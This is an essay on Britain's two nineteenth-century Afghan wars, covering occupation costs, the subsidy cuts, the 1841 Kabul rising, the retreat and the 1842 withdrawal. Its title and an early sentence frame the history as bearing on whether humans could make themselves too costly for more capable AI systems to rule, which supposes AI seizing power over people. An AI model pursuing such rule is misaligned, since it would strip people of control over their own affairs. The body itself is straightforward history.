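# Making occupation too costly to hold: Afghanistan's wars with Britain, and whether humans could do the same against more capable AI

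## What happened in Britain's first two Afghan wars?

The First (1838–1842) and Second (1878–1881) Anglo-Afghan Wars were British invasions of Afghanistan from India. Each time, the British rulers of India wanted a friendly ruler in Kabul who would keep Russia away from their frontier. Their armies, made up largely of Indian soldiers, won most of the battles but lost several, one of them catastrophically, and both times they withdrew. In 1842 they left the throne open to Dost Mohammad, the man they had invaded to remove. In 1880 they offered it to Abdur Rahman, who had been living in exile under Russian protection.

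In both wars, the last British army in the field won its battle before it left. The wars are therefore relevant to whether humans could make themselves too costly for far more capable AI systems to rule.

### Russia and the road to India

Afghanistan lay between British India and the Russian Empire. British officials feared that Russia, or Persia under Russian influence, would invade India through the Afghan passes or gain enough influence in Kabul to stir up unrest in India. In November 1837 a Persian army with Russian advisers laid siege to Herat, the main city of western Afghanistan. Soon afterwards a Russian officer arrived in Kabul, where a British envoy, Alexander Burnes, was already negotiating with Dost Mohammad.

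Dost Mohammad would have preferred the British. He wanted their help in recovering Peshawar, which the Sikh kingdom of the Punjab had seized in 1834, but the British refused because the Sikhs were their allies. He then turned to the Russian envoy, and the Governor-General of India, Lord Auckland, concluded that he was hostile.

Historians of the time disagreed about how serious the Russian threat was. John William Kaye condemned the invasion in his history of the first war (Project Gutenberg), but he thought the danger was real. He argued that if Herat had fallen, Russia would have gained a hold in Afghanistan that Britain could not have undone. *The Afghan Wars 1839-42 and 1878-80* (Forbes, 2005), a Victorian account reissued as an ebook, treats the danger as mostly imaginary and points out that Herat was more than 1,200 miles from the British frontier.

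The British also disagreed about the remedy. Supporters of the forward policy wanted to defend India from positions inside or beyond Afghanistan. Diver, in *Kabul to Kandahar*, calls their opponents the "backward" school. They regarded the river Indus as India's natural boundary and preferred to leave the tribes beyond it alone unless forced to fight them.

### Who governed India, and who paid

In 1838 the East India Company, a trading company that had become a territorial government, ruled British India through a Governor-General in India, Lord Auckland. In London, a government department called the Board of Control supervised the Company's directors, and a committee of those directors had to sign whatever despatches the Board gave it. John Cam Hobhouse, the Board's president, later told a parliamentary committee that he had made the Afghan war himself, without the directors' knowledge.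 But Forbes notes that Hobhouse had also told the Commons that his despatch setting out the policy crossed with one from Auckland announcing that the expedition had already begun. Either way, the directors, most of whom opposed the war, had no real say in it.

The East India Company's treasury paid for the first war. Kaye believed that ministers in London pressed Auckland harder because they knew the Company would pay and British voters would not hold them to account, but that is his interpretation of their motives.

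The Crown took over from the Company after the Indian uprising of 1857, so by the second war a viceroy headed the Government of India, the British administration funded by Indian taxpayers. The Government of India Act of 1858, as quoted by an MP in Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, put Indian spending under the control of a Secretary of State and his council in London. In December 1878 ministers asked the Commons, in a resolution recorded in Hansard, to let Indian revenues meet the cost of the new campaign. After fighting resumed in 1879, the Liberal MP Henry Fawcett objected to charging India with the whole cost. He argued in a motion printed in Hansard that this was unjust, because ministers had themselves called it a war in the joint interest of Britain and India.

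Britain eventually paid a share. In March 1881 a new government proposed a contribution of £5,000,000, according to Hansard. That August The Spectator reported total war spending of £23,412,000, including frontier railways. On those figures, India paid nearly four-fifths. The people in London who could start or stop a war therefore felt its cost mainly through complaints from the Indian administration, which had to find the money.

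### How Afghan rulers governed

Afghanistan lacked the kind of government the British were used to running. The Durrani dynasty, which founded the Afghan state in 1747, had depended on khans, the chiefs of the Pashtun clans, who led their own men in battle. According to Encyclopaedia Iranica's *AFGHANISTAN xi. Administration*, neither the kings nor the khans were strong enough to control the other. Most royal revenue came from conquered provinces in India, while many districts at home paid nothing. Pack animals carried all goods, and a journey between two major cities took at least a month, so kings had little choice but to hand power to governors and local notables. The kings also sold private contractors the right to collect taxes.

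The dynasty had lost its empire by 1818, along with its revenue from India. Dost Mohammad, from a rival family, took control of Kabul in 1826. His half-brothers held Kandahar, and a prince of the old dynasty kept Herat. Dost Mohammad had one infantry division drilled in the European manner. Afghan rulers otherwise relied on tribal chiefs for fighting men and, as the historian Stephanie Cronin describes, repaid the chiefs with land, tax remissions and plunder.

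Barfield (2012), in *Centralization/Decentralization in the Dynamics of Afghan History*, compares the usual pattern of state control to a Swiss cheese. The state ruled the cities, irrigated plains and trade routes, where nearly all the wealth was, and did not try to govern the holes directly. In the mountains it worked through local leaders, access to trade and occasional punitive expeditions. It could also pay a chief a subsidy, a regular sum in return for peace, open roads or obedience. The chiefs' own authority was limited too. Among the Ghilzai, a large group of Pashtun clans, a British envoy of the early nineteenth century found that no khan would step in to settle a serious dispute. An invader who seized Kabul therefore had to keep negotiating, with few officials whose orders anyone in the hills would follow.

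### The first war, 1838–42

Auckland published his reasons for war at Simla on 1 October 1838. He wrote that India needed "an ally who is interested in resisting aggression" on its western frontier. He had chosen Shah Shuja, a Durrani king who had lost his throne in 1809 and was living in India on a British pension of 4,000 rupees (£400) a month. Auckland promised that the British army would withdraw once Shah Shuja was secure. The Persians had already abandoned the siege of Herat on 9 September, which in Kaye's view removed the expedition's one legitimate purpose. When the news reached Auckland, he ordered the expedition to go ahead anyway.

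Shah Shuja was a client ruler, meaning a local ruler whom an outside power installs or accepts and then supports with money, arms or troops. Even the soldiers who marched under his name were recruits from Company territory, with Company officers and pay.

In the spring of 1839 General John Keane led about 20,000 men through the Bolan Pass, according to the National Army Museum's *First Afghan War*. They took Kandahar without a fight in April and stormed the fortress of Ghazni in July, with 200 of their men killed or wounded. Dost Mohammad fled, and Shah Shuja entered Kabul in August. Most of the army then returned to India, leaving about 8,000 troops behind. In November 1840 Dost Mohammad beat a British force at Parwan Darra but then surrendered, and the British sent him to India.

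A year later the British cut their subsidies to the chiefs, Kabul rose against them, and in January 1842 Afghan tribesmen destroyed the garrison as it tried to retreat through the mountains. British forces elsewhere held out. Robert Sale's brigade broke the siege of Jalalabad in April, and William Nott kept Kandahar. A relief army under George Pollock came through the Khyber Pass, reached Jalalabad later that month, and marched on towards Kabul in the summer. In September it beat Akbar Khan, Dost Mohammad's son and the leader of the rising, at Tezeen and retook Kabul. Pollock recovered 95 hostages, wrecked the bazaar and set out for India on 12 October. By then Akbar Khan's supporters had murdered Shah Shuja. The British released Dost Mohammad, who took back his throne and kept it until he died in 1863.

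### The second war, 1878–81

Dost Mohammad's son Sher Ali won the civil war that followed his father's death. He enlarged the regular army and set up workshops to make its equipment, raising taxes to pay for both. In July 1878 a Russian mission arrived in Kabul uninvited. The viceroy, Lord Lytton, insisted that Sher Ali receive a British mission too. The Afghans turned it back at the Khyber Pass in September, and Lytton decided to replace Sher Ali.

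The invasion began on 21 November with three columns totalling about 40,000 men, according to the National Army Museum's *Second Afghan War*. One captured Ali Masjid, the fort that guards the Khyber, and another occupied Kandahar. The third, under Frederick Roberts, outflanked 18,000 Afghans with a night march and drove them off the pass at Peiwar Kotal. Sher Ali fled north and died in February 1879. In May his son Yakub Khan signed the Treaty of Gandamak, which gave Britain control of Afghan foreign policy and a resident envoy in Kabul. On 3 September mutinous Afghan soldiers and a Kabul crowd killed the envoy, Louis Cavagnari, along with his staff and guards.

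Roberts returned, won at Charasiab in October and occupied Kabul. In December an uprising drove his troops from the city into their fortified camp at Sherpur, where they repelled a mass attack before retaking the city. By the following summer the British were looking for someone to take over Kabul, and in July 1880 they chose Abdur Rahman, Sher Ali's nephew. That same month Ayub Khan, one of Sher Ali's sons, overwhelmed a British-Indian brigade at Maiwand and then besieged Kandahar.

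Roberts set out from Kabul to relieve Kandahar with 9,986 men and 8,134 camp followers, according to *General Roberts' March from Kabul to Kandahar*, a page by the family-history society FIBIS. He covered some 300 miles in 20 days and defeated Ayub Khan on 1 September. The victory made Roberts famous, but, as Blanken (2019) notes, it did not stop the withdrawal. British troops had left Kabul by the end of that summer, and the last troops left Kandahar in April 1881.

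| Date | Fight | Winner | Who held Kabul afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1839 | Ghazni | British | Shah Shuja, with British troops (from August) |
| Nov 1840 | Parwan Darra | Afghans | Shah Shuja, with British troops |
| Nov 1841–Jan 1842 | Kabul rising and retreat | Afghans | Rival Afghan leaders |
| April 1842 | Jalalabad | British | Rival Afghan leaders |
| Sept 1842 | Tezeen | British | British for about a month, then Afghans |
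| Nov–Dec 1878 | Ali Masjid, Peiwar Kotal | British | Sher Ali, then Yakub Khan |
| Sept 1879 | Attack on the British Residency | Afghans | Yakub Khan |
| Oct 1879 | Charasiab | British | British |
| Dec 1879 | Sherpur | British, after losing the city for some days | British |
| April 1880 | Ahmed Khel | British | British |
| July 1880 | Maiwand | Afghans | Abdur Rahman, as the British left |
| Sept 1880 | Kandahar | British | Abdur Rahman |

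The Afghans outlasted the British, but they also won some of the battles. They wiped out the Kabul garrison in 1842, and at Maiwand they broke a brigade in the open field, though with an army that may have been ten times its size. But they could not keep the British from coming back. Pollock reached Kabul about eight months after the retreat. Roberts reached it about five weeks after Cavagnari's death, and he defeated Ayub Khan five weeks after Maiwand.

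### Taking and holding

Several experienced men foresaw the difficulty before the first army marched. Mountstuart Elphinstone, who had led a British mission to the Afghan court thirty years earlier, told Burnes he had no doubt that 27,000 men, if they could be fed, would take Kandahar and Kabul and set up Shah Shuja. But he thought it hopeless to keep Shah Shuja there, in a poor, cold and remote country. The Duke of Wellington expected the trouble to start where the military successes ended, and predicted "a perennial march into that country". Kaye quotes both men, as well as Henry Tucker, a Company director, who warned that Shah Shuja would need a large force to keep him in power 800 miles from the British frontier.

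All three distinguished the cost of taking a country from the cost of holding it, which is what a conqueror spends each year to keep and govern territory it has taken. The conqueror can compare that cost with the yield, which is what the territory returns each year in revenue and strategic value. A battle can settle who takes a city, but the cost of holding it depends on how many troops must stay, how far their supplies have to travel, and how many people nearby are willing to fight or have to be paid not to.

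Kaye observed in the volume reprinted as *History of The War In Afghanistan* (2024) that by August 1839 the British had done everything they had undertaken to do. On Auckland's own terms the army should then have gone home, but it plainly could not. The occupation was also growing more expensive. Before the troops had even reached Afghanistan, William Macnaghten, the envoy to Shah Shuja's court, doubted that 50,000 rupees a month, or £60,000 a year, would cover the king's expenses. Afghan revenue was unlikely to make up the difference, since earlier kings had lived off their Indian provinces. Any benefit to Britain therefore had to be mostly strategic, and its value depended on how serious a Russian threat the occupation warded off.

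Barfield concludes that the British left because they judged leaving more beneficial than staying, and that military defeat did not force them out. This fits the order of events in the final departures of October 1842 and April 1881. It fits January 1842 poorly, when a column left Kabul on terms its enemies had dictated and almost none of it arrived. Afghan victories also affected the British decision, because each one showed how many more troops a secure occupation would need.

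Persian, Mongol, Mughal and other rulers governed Afghanistan's cities and plains, some of them for centuries, so the country was not impossible to hold. According to Barfield, they were able to do this because they left the poor hill districts largely to themselves and did not try to remake Afghan society, whereas the British set about modernising the country's army, politics and economy.

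## Why did the first occupation collapse in 1841?

The occupation collapsed soon after the British tried to make it cheaper. By 1841 the British government in India was struggling to pay to keep Shah Shuja on the throne, so the envoy, William Macnaghten, cut the subsidies to the chiefs around Kabul, and the revolt that followed destroyed the garrison. The cost of holding Afghanistan explains the cuts, but it only partly explains why so many rival chiefs joined the revolt, and it hardly explains why thousands of soldiers stood by while a riot grew into a siege.

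### Why the bill kept growing

Nobody had planned to pay for a long occupation. According to Forbes, the plan in early summer 1838 was for Shah Shuja to march home with his British-paid troops and no British army in support. Auckland then accepted that Shuja would also need a couple of British regiments. The commander-in-chief, Henry Fane, refused to send so small a force so far, and Auckland decided to send an army.

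Auckland hoped to bring most of the army back. In an official memorandum of August 1839, which Kaye summarises in *History of The War In Afghanistan*, he judged that five or six regiments would keep Shah Shuja on his throne. But by October, most of the Bengal division was staying for the winter. Macnaghten had asked for more troops after a political officer, an official who dealt with local rulers, returned from the Hindu Kush with exaggerated stories of the allies Dost Mohammad was finding there.

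Kaye puts the cost of supporting Shah Shuja at £1.25 million a year or more. Jasper Nicolls, Fane's successor and a member of Auckland's council, listed the expenses in his journal for May 1841. India was paying for at least 16,000 troops north of Quetta, counting the Shah's own force, and for another 9,000, more than a third of the total, along the route up from the sea between Karachi and Quetta. It was also paying for 28 political officers, part of the Shah's expenses, an allowance for the captive Dost Mohammad, barracks, and a fort or two. Nicolls also worried that the silver India sent to Afghanistan did not come back.

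Taxes brought in very little. Early in 1841, Macnaghten told a colleague that people in most districts had paid no revenue for thirty years unless troops forced them to. Collecting taxes therefore meant spending more on soldiers. He regarded the country as an outer defence for India that would be expensive to maintain, and he hoped that Shah Shuja would one day raise enough revenue to cover his expenses.

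India's reserves were falling faster than Auckland admitted. In March 1841 he told his council that the government's resources were only about £1 million lower than when the army had crossed the Indus. The Accountant-General expected the fall to reach £3.75 million by the end of April, equal to three years of spending on Afghanistan. Some of that money may have gone elsewhere, since Britain was also at war with China. But demands from the north were growing. In March the provinces nearest Afghanistan asked for £500,000, and within a week they raised the request to £800,000.

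### Leave, or send a bigger army

On 31 December 1840, the Secret Committee in London, the group of directors who signed the Board of Control's despatches, warned that Shah Shuja would need British troops for many years. It told Auckland's government to choose between a speedy retreat and a considerable increase in the army, and said there was "no middle course to pursue with safety and with honour". The committee preferred abandoning the country and openly admitting failure to staying with a small force. After news of Dost Mohammad's surrender reached London, it wrote again on 2 January 1841 to say that it had not changed its mind.

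The committee argued for a larger army partly on grounds of cost. It said that a strong garrison, though expensive, would hardly cost more than repeated revolts in a half-subdued country, each of which would force the government into a sudden and costly effort. On this reasoning, a small garrison saves money only while the country stays quiet, and it also makes revolt more likely.

At the end of March 1841, Auckland considered whether to stay in Afghanistan. The council's civilians agreed with him that Britain should stay, although one of them, Henry Prinsep, warned that it would cost £1.25 million a year and that he saw no way of raising the extra revenue. The two military members gave no opinion. One of them, Nicolls, wrote that a colleague had never circulated Auckland's note asking for their views, and Kaye could not decide whether that was negligence or a trick. Nicolls would have told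 Auckland that India could not stand the drain. Two months later he wrote that Britain would have to withdraw unless it gained a large part of the Punjab to help pay for Kabul.

Auckland's government continued the occupation but did not send the large reinforcement. It opened a loan at 5 per cent to pay for the occupation, but money came in slowly because lenders could earn 12 to 18 per cent on short loans elsewhere. When Macnaghten, in Kabul, heard about the loan, he asked what it could be for and guessed it was for China.

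### What the subsidies bought

The garrison's shortest route to India ran east from Kabul through a chain of narrow passes to Jalalabad and Peshawar. Mail, supplies and reinforcements travelled along it, and the eastern Ghilzai lived in the hills above. The British paid the Ghilzai chiefs a subsidy of a few thousand pounds, and in return the chiefs kept the road open and answered for robberies on it. Without that arrangement, the British would have needed a brigade to guard the road, with soldiers on the heights every time a convoy passed.

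Kaye writes that the bayonet and the money-bag kept the chiefs in order. Earlier rulers had used other methods, and Macnaghten explained in a letter of 25 September 1841 why these were no longer available. The Durrani kings had led the tribes off to conquer their neighbours. Dost Mohammad's family had shared power with some chiefs and set others against each other. The British, Macnaghten wrote, had made Shah Shuja follow European ideas of policy, and so had left all his enemies intact, "powerless, only because we are here". He meant this as an argument against leaving. It also meant that two years of British help had brought the king no closer to ruling alone, and that the British could reduce their costs only by cutting troops or payments.

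### The cuts of autumn 1841

By September Macnaghten was under pressure. The Secret Committee kept writing, Calcutta was ordering spending cuts, and the Conservatives, who disliked the whole enterprise, were about to take office in London. In the same letter he admitted that £1.25 million was "an awful outlay" but blamed half of it on an unnecessary army in Upper Sindh, to the south, whose costs he expected to end. He felt certain that 30 lakhs, or £300,000 a year, would soon cover everything. Even without the Sindh costs, he would have had to cut another £325,000 or so to reach that figure.

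He believed that the Shah's own force, with one European regiment at Kabul and another at Kandahar, could keep the whole country in order, so he did not intend to ask for more soldiers. He also began cutting the chiefs' stipends.

Macnaghten was well aware that the cuts were politically dangerous, according to Malcolm Yapp's *The Revolutions of 1841–2 in Afghanistan* (1964), which draws on the secret correspondence. They affected all the chiefs around the capital: the Ghilzai, the men of Kohistan to the north, the Kabul notables, the Mohmands to the east, and even the Qizilbash, a Shia community of Persian descent who had more reason than most to want British protection. The chiefs protested without success, then met in secret and swore to support one another.

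The Ghilzai had grievances of their own. According to a report by political officer George Macgregor, which Kaye quotes, a brother of Dost Mohammad had once reduced their pay by 13,000 rupees. Shah Shuja's return in 1839 had restored the money, and now the British withdrew it again. Officials also held the chiefs responsible for thefts outside their territory.

Thirteen thousand rupees was worth £1,300. Macgregor did not say what period the sum covered, and some accounts of the cuts also give a figure of 40,000 rupees. Even if the chiefs lost 40,000 rupees every month, the saving would have been £48,000 a year, less than 4 per cent of what the occupation cost.

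The eastern Ghilzai chiefs left Kabul around the beginning of October, occupied the passes, plundered a caravan and blocked the road. The government sent Hamza Khan, the governor of the Ghilzai, to bring them back. He had been responsible for imposing the stipend cuts, in which he lost part of his own, and, if Kaye is right, he had encouraged the chiefs to resist.

Macnaghten then had to use troops to secure the passes, a job he had stopped paying the chiefs to do. An infantry regiment marched out on 9 October with cavalry, guns and engineers, and the Ghilzai attacked its camp that night, one day's march from Kabul. Robert Sale followed with a second regiment and cleared the first pass on the 12th, although the Ghilzai wounded him at the outset. Three infantry regiments were soon on the road. Some of these men were due to return to India anyway, and Macnaghten joked that the rebels had been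 kind to choose a convenient moment.

Macgregor met the chiefs at Tezeen and conceded their main demands. He restored their pay, freed them from responsibility for robberies outside their boundaries, and admitted that "harsh and unjust" British measures had caused the revolt. The attacks continued, and Sale's force lost more than a hundred killed and wounded when hillmen attacked its rearguard between Jagdalak and Gandamak. The chiefs claimed that they could not control their tribesmen. Kaye treats this as an old excuse, but it may well have been true, because Ghilzai khans had little authority over their own people. Either way, paying the chiefs again did not reopen the road. Macnaghten begged for Sale's brigade in November, but it marched to Jalalabad and stayed there.

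### The Kabul rising

On the evening of 1 November a group of chiefs met at a house in Kabul. One of them, Abdullah Khan of the Achakzai clan, had lost his chiefship under Shah Shuja. Alexander Burnes, who was expecting to succeed Macnaghten as envoy, had recently called him a dog and threatened to have the king cut off his ears. Abdullah Khan proposed attacking Burnes's house in the city. The others agreed, but none of them planned to take part themselves, because they expected the British to retaliate at once.

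The crowd that gathered the next morning was small at first, with estimates ranging from 30 men to a little under 300. Burnes had ignored several warnings. He refused to leave, spoke to the crowd from a gallery and finally offered it large sums to spare his brother and himself. The attackers killed both of them and another officer. They also looted the treasury next door, where Captain Johnson, paymaster of the Shah's troops, kept 170,000 rupees. The plunder drew in thousands more people.

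About 6,000 troops were within half an hour's march. Johnson thought 300 men could have ended the disturbance in the morning, but that 3,000 would not have been enough by the afternoon. Several Afghan leaders later told British officers much the same. Only Shah Shuja tried to put the rising down that day. His regiment dragged its guns into the narrow streets, got stuck and came back without them.

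The commander in Kabul was William Elphinstone (not the Mountstuart Elphinstone who had predicted trouble before the war). He wrote to Macnaghten that they must see what the morning brought. Most of his troops lived in the cantonments, a camp on low ground outside the city. The camp stretched for nearly a mile, and its ramparts were so feeble that an officer had ridden a pony over them. The troops' food was in a separate fort about 400 yards away, guarded by 80 men. Elphinstone sent two parties to help the guard, but Afghan marksmen drove both back. He promised another, then put it off until morning. By then the guard had dug its way out under the wall. The troops watched from the ramparts as thousands of people carried off their supplies. Kaye believes that this sight, more than the death of Burnes, persuaded those who had been waiting to see which side would win to join the uprising.

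### Trying to buy a way out

Macnaghten again tried to buy support, working through Mohan Lal, an Indian secretary in British service who was hiding in the Qizilbash quarter. He offered the Ghilzai chiefs 200,000 rupees, with a quarter of it in advance, then withdrew the offer before they had settled the terms, which offended them deeply. He renewed it a few days later. He also promised 100,000 rupees to the leader of the Qizilbash and let Mohan Lal commit up to 500,000 in all. John Conolly, a member of Macnaghten's staff, offered 10,000 rupees for the head of each principal rebel.

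| What the money was for, 1841 | Rupees | Pounds |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting Shah Shuja for a year | 12,500,000 | 1,250,000 |
| Macnaghten's target for a year's spending | 3,000,000 | 300,000 |
| Cut in Ghilzai pay, according to Macgregor | 13,000 | 1,300 |
| Looted from the paymaster's treasury | 170,000 | 17,000 |
| Offered to the Ghilzai chiefs in November | 200,000 | 20,000 |
| Limit on Mohan Lal's promises | 500,000 | 50,000 |

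None of these offers worked. Kaye argued that the movement had grown too large for bribes, with too many people to satisfy and too many conflicting interests. The offers were also hard to believe, because Macnaghten had just cut these men's pay and preferred to make promises, releasing little cash until he saw results. The chiefs could also see that the garrison was losing. A payment that had kept the peace in August was worth much less in November, when a chief could hope for a share of everything in the British camp.

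Macnaghten was still dealing with several factions at once when Akbar Khan, Dost Mohammad's son, killed him at a meeting on 23 December. Elphinstone and the political officer Eldred Pottinger then completed the treaty Macnaghten had been negotiating. The British agreed to leave Kabul, Ghazni, Jalalabad and Kandahar, to give up all but nine of their guns, and to leave six officers behind until Dost Mohammad came home.

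The Afghan leaders also promised in the treaty, which Kaye prints in full, to make no alliance with any power except Britain, so long as the Governor-General agreed to help them against foreign invasion. Auckland had gone to war for something close to this, and they were offering it on condition that his army leave. It is doubtful that they could have kept the promise, since within weeks they were fighting one another for control of Kabul.

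### The retreat

By the usual count, about 4,500 soldiers and 12,000 camp followers left Kabul on 6 January 1842. They were short of food in midwinter, and their road ran through passes the Ghilzai had held since October. The attacks began on the first day. Akbar Khan travelled alongside them, negotiating and taking hostages. It is unclear how far he wanted to stop the killing or could have.

Captain Johnson was there near the end, when the survivors had reached Jagdalak, and recorded how the local chiefs told Akbar Khan that they wanted the British dead and would not take money. One of Akbar Khan's allies offered them 60,000 rupees, then asked Johnson whether the British would pay 200,000 for a safe passage. Elphinstone agreed. But some of the chiefs had a reason to refuse whatever the price, since an army that reached India could come back. They reminded Akbar Khan that they had once begged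 his father to kill Burnes, because he would go home and return with an army.

By then, about 2,000 people were left, by Johnson's estimate. The last organised body of soldiers died at Gandamak. On 13 January an army surgeon, William Brydon, rode into Jalalabad, the only European to complete the march. Akbar Khan was holding a number of officers, women and children, and some Indian soldiers and followers also survived, but the Kabul garrison no longer existed as a force. The garrison at Ghazni surrendered in March and was also destroyed as a force.

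### How much did cost explain?

Elphinstone's unfitness for command explains a good deal of the disaster. Gout had crippled him, he had no experience of India, and on the morning of the rising his horse fell on him. He took advice from anyone who offered it and tended to follow whoever had spoken last. But saving money had little to do with his appointment. Auckland chose him against the advice of Nicolls, who wanted William Nott, an able general already in the country whom the political officers disliked. The engineers had wanted the troops inside the Bala Hissar, the citadel of Kabul, but Macnaghten had let Shah Shuja have the barracks there for his harem, so the position of the cantonments was not chosen to save money either.

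A better general might well have crushed the riot on 2 November, but he would still have had a closed road, a revolt in Kohistan and a government that could not afford reinforcements. Kaye, who is harsh on Elphinstone, blames Macnaghten equally for the delay that morning. Macnaghten had been dismissing warnings for weeks. When Pottinger reported from Kohistan that a conspiracy was forming, Macnaghten thought him an alarmist. Brigadier Roberts, father of the Frederick Roberts who fought in the second war, had already lost his command of the Shah's troops after a series of unwelcome predictions. Macnaghten was about to leave for Bombay as its new governor and wanted to hand over a quiet country. Auckland was therefore judging the cost of the occupation from the reports of a man who had good reason to say that the cost would soon fall.

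Many Afghans hated the occupation for reasons that had nothing to do with subsidies. Kaye writes, with obvious reluctance, that British officers' affairs with Kabul women had been an open scandal for two years and that complaints brought no redress. The officers had also sent for their families, built houses and planted gardens, which suggested that they meant to stay. Yapp cites a newsletter from March 1842, after the British had gone, about a woman and her lover who had murdered her husband. A judge ordered both to be stoned to death, and people in the city remarked approvingly that they would never have had such justice under the British. This resentment helps to explain why the crowd refused Burnes's money and the chiefs at Jagdalak refused Elphinstone's. It explains less well why the revolt came in 1841, because the offence had been going on since 1839.

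Yapp argues that the British were threatening the chiefs' position. A chief's standing depended on supplying the ruler with horsemen. The British were raising new Afghan regiments under their own officers, which made the chiefs less necessary, and were also reviewing the cost of the old cavalry. According to Yapp's notes, officials raised the value they set on grain by 50 to 100 per cent, which would have cut the real pay of anyone paid in grain. Yapp also points to high inflation, which was probably caused in part by the silver that Nicolls saw draining out of India. The new regiments were not very reliable. When the rising spread to Kohistan, the men of one regiment killed their British commander.

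This explanation is the broadest, because it accounts for the range of people who rebelled. At a conference in December, Macnaghten met the heads of nearly all the chief tribes in the country. The explanation also fits the earlier revolts, which the subsidy cuts cannot explain. There had been fighting in the Ghilzai country in 1840, and the Durranis around Kandahar, Shah Shuja's own people, had rebelled repeatedly. *Disturbances in western Afghanistan, 1839–41* (1963), an earlier article by Yapp, points out that the Kandahar districts were still under the revenue officials who had served Dost Mohammad's family. Durranis who had expected a Durrani king to change things would therefore have faced the same tax collectors as before.

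The British had beaten those earlier revolts one at a time. The stipend cuts of 1841 gave the Ghilzai, the Kohistanis and the Kabul chiefs, who had little else in common, the same complaint in the same month. The need to save money and the threat to the chiefs are hard to separate here, because the stipends that officials in Calcutta saw as an expense were also proof of a chief's rank and his means of paying his followers.

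Cost therefore accounts best for the timing of the revolt and the small size of the garrison. It explains part of the chiefs' anger and very little of the military collapse. India was still solvent enough to borrow, and the money Macnaghten saved by cutting payments to the Ghilzai would have made no difference to its finances.

The chiefs seem to have expected much less than a collapse. Kaye reports that most of those behind the attack on Burnes saw it as a warning, after which the British would be glad to withdraw in the spring. This was a reasonable guess, since the Secret Committee had already said it would rather abandon Afghanistan than hold it with a small force, and Macnaghten feared that the incoming government would order the country abandoned.

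## Why did Britain leave in 1842 after retaking Kabul?

Britain decided to leave Afghanistan before it retook Kabul. Lord Ellenborough, who replaced Auckland as Governor-General in February 1842, ordered both British armies in the country to withdraw that April. In the summer he let them march on Kabul before withdrawing. They went to recover prisoners and restore Britain's military reputation, and neither purpose required them to stay.

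### The orders to withdraw

Auckland had already begun to abandon his policy. According to Kaye's *History of The War In Afghanistan*, the news of the Kabul rising convinced him that he should withdraw the remaining garrisons safely rather than try to reconquer the country. He also did not want to commit his successor, whose party opposed the war, to a new campaign. On 19 February 1842 his government told the Secret Committee that it had now given "clear and positive" orders to withdraw from Jalalabad.

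Ellenborough had opposed the war from the start. *Anglo-Afghan Relations, 1798-1878* (Khan, 1950) describes a memorandum Ellenborough wrote in April 1839, while the first army was still on its way to Kabul. He calculated that Britain would need 25,000 to 30,000 men to control Shah Shuja's subjects and face a Persian army trained by Russians. Reserves would bring the total to 50,000, and the expense would paralyse the government of India. By 1841 the occupation was already using about 25,000 men, even though there was no Persian army to fight.

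In his first important letter as Governor-General, on 15 March 1842, Ellenborough told the commander-in-chief, Nicolls, that Britain no longer had to risk its armies for Shah Shuja. He put the safety of the garrisons first, and after that he wanted to strike "some signal and decisive blow" so that Afghans and Indians would see that Britain was leaving by choice. Even in this letter, the most aggressive he wrote that spring, he assumed that the army would leave.

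He then learned that Afghans had beaten back Brigadier Richard England, who was bringing supplies from Quetta to Kandahar. On 19 April he ordered Nott to evacuate Kandahar. The same day his secretary told Nicolls that Pollock's army would also withdraw behind the Indus, "because the reasons for our first crossing the Indus have ceased to exist".

A letter of 28 April is the best evidence that victory would not have changed the decision to withdraw. Ellenborough had begun to suspect that Pollock had already advanced and taken Kabul. If so, his secretary wrote, it would "in no respect vary" the Governor-General's policy, and the only safe course was still to bring the army back.

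Pollock and Nott both wanted to advance. Pollock replied on 13 May that an immediate retreat would look like a defeat and would make it harder to free the prisoners. He added that he lacked the transport animals to move, which was true, but Kaye thinks he was also glad of the excuse. Yet Pollock was asking only for time, and did not want either army to remain in Afghanistan beyond November.

Nott prepared to obey, though he disliked the order. *India and Lord Ellenborough*, a hostile tract, sums up the Governor-General's messages to Nott as "retire, retire, retire". Henry Rawlinson, the political officer at Kandahar, expected the whole country to rise once people knew the British were leaving, and doubted that anyone would then sell them camels. He therefore proposed collecting the animals on the pretext of an advance on Kabul.

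Ellenborough gave way in stages. On 1 June he let Pollock stay until October. On 4 July he told both generals that withdrawal was still the policy, but that Nott could choose to withdraw through Ghazni, Kabul and Jalalabad, and that Pollock could move to Kabul to help him. This detour would take Nott some 300 miles deeper into Afghanistan.

Kaye thought the letter to Nott was either cunning or feeble, because the generals would take the blame for a failure while Ellenborough would share the credit for a success. Khan is more forgiving, noting that a general so far away needed some freedom to judge for himself. Public anger probably influenced Ellenborough too. Most of the British in India wanted an advance, and he had heard from England that his former colleagues in government would not welcome a retreat that left the prisoners behind.

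| Date in 1842 | Decision or event |
|---|---|
| 19 February | Auckland's government reports firm orders to withdraw from Jalalabad |
| 15 March | Ellenborough plans to strike a blow and then withdraw |
| 19 April | He orders Nott to leave Kandahar |
| 28 April | He tells Pollock that taking Kabul would not change the policy |
| 4 July | He allows both generals to go by way of Kabul |
| 15 September | Pollock reaches Kabul |
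| 1 October | Ellenborough dates his proclamation; the last troops leave Quetta |
| 12 October | The army leaves Kabul |
| 25 October | Ellenborough announces that he will free Dost Mohammad |

### The march on Kabul

Ellenborough had worked hard to find transport animals to bring the armies home, and the generals used them to advance. Nott left Kandahar on 9 August. According to Forbes, he sent the weaker part of his force back to India through Quetta and took the rest north, so the British had given up Kandahar five weeks before they reached Kabul. He beat about 10,000 Afghans on the way, found Ghazni abandoned and destroyed its citadel. On Ellenborough's orders he also took gates said to have come from a Hindu temple at Somnath, in India.

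Pollock started from Jalalabad on 20 August and took about 8,000 men on to Kabul. His infantry drove the Ghilzai off the heights at Jagdalak, where they had attacked the retreating garrison in January. At Tezeen on 13 September he fought Akbar Khan's force of about 15,000. Forbes puts Pollock's losses there at 32 killed and 130 wounded. The army then marched through the pass where much of the garrison had died, and one officer recorded that the gun wheels crushed their comrades' bones for four or five miles. Pollock camped outside Kabul on 15 September, and Nott arrived two days later.

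This easy victory is poor evidence that Britain could have held the country easily. Pollock could keep his regiments together, but an occupying force, as Khan points out, has to spread out.

### The prisoners and the bazaar

Akbar Khan had been trying to trade his prisoners since April. His first proposals included a British withdrawal and the release of his father, Dost Mohammad. He then asked for an amnesty, 800,000 rupees (£80,000) to start him off, and control of the country if the British meant to leave. Pollock offered 200,000 rupees (£20,000). In the summer Akbar Khan demanded a written promise that the army would withdraw. Ellenborough had ordered a withdrawal in April, but Pollock would not promise one because he now expected to reach Kabul and did not want to commit himself.

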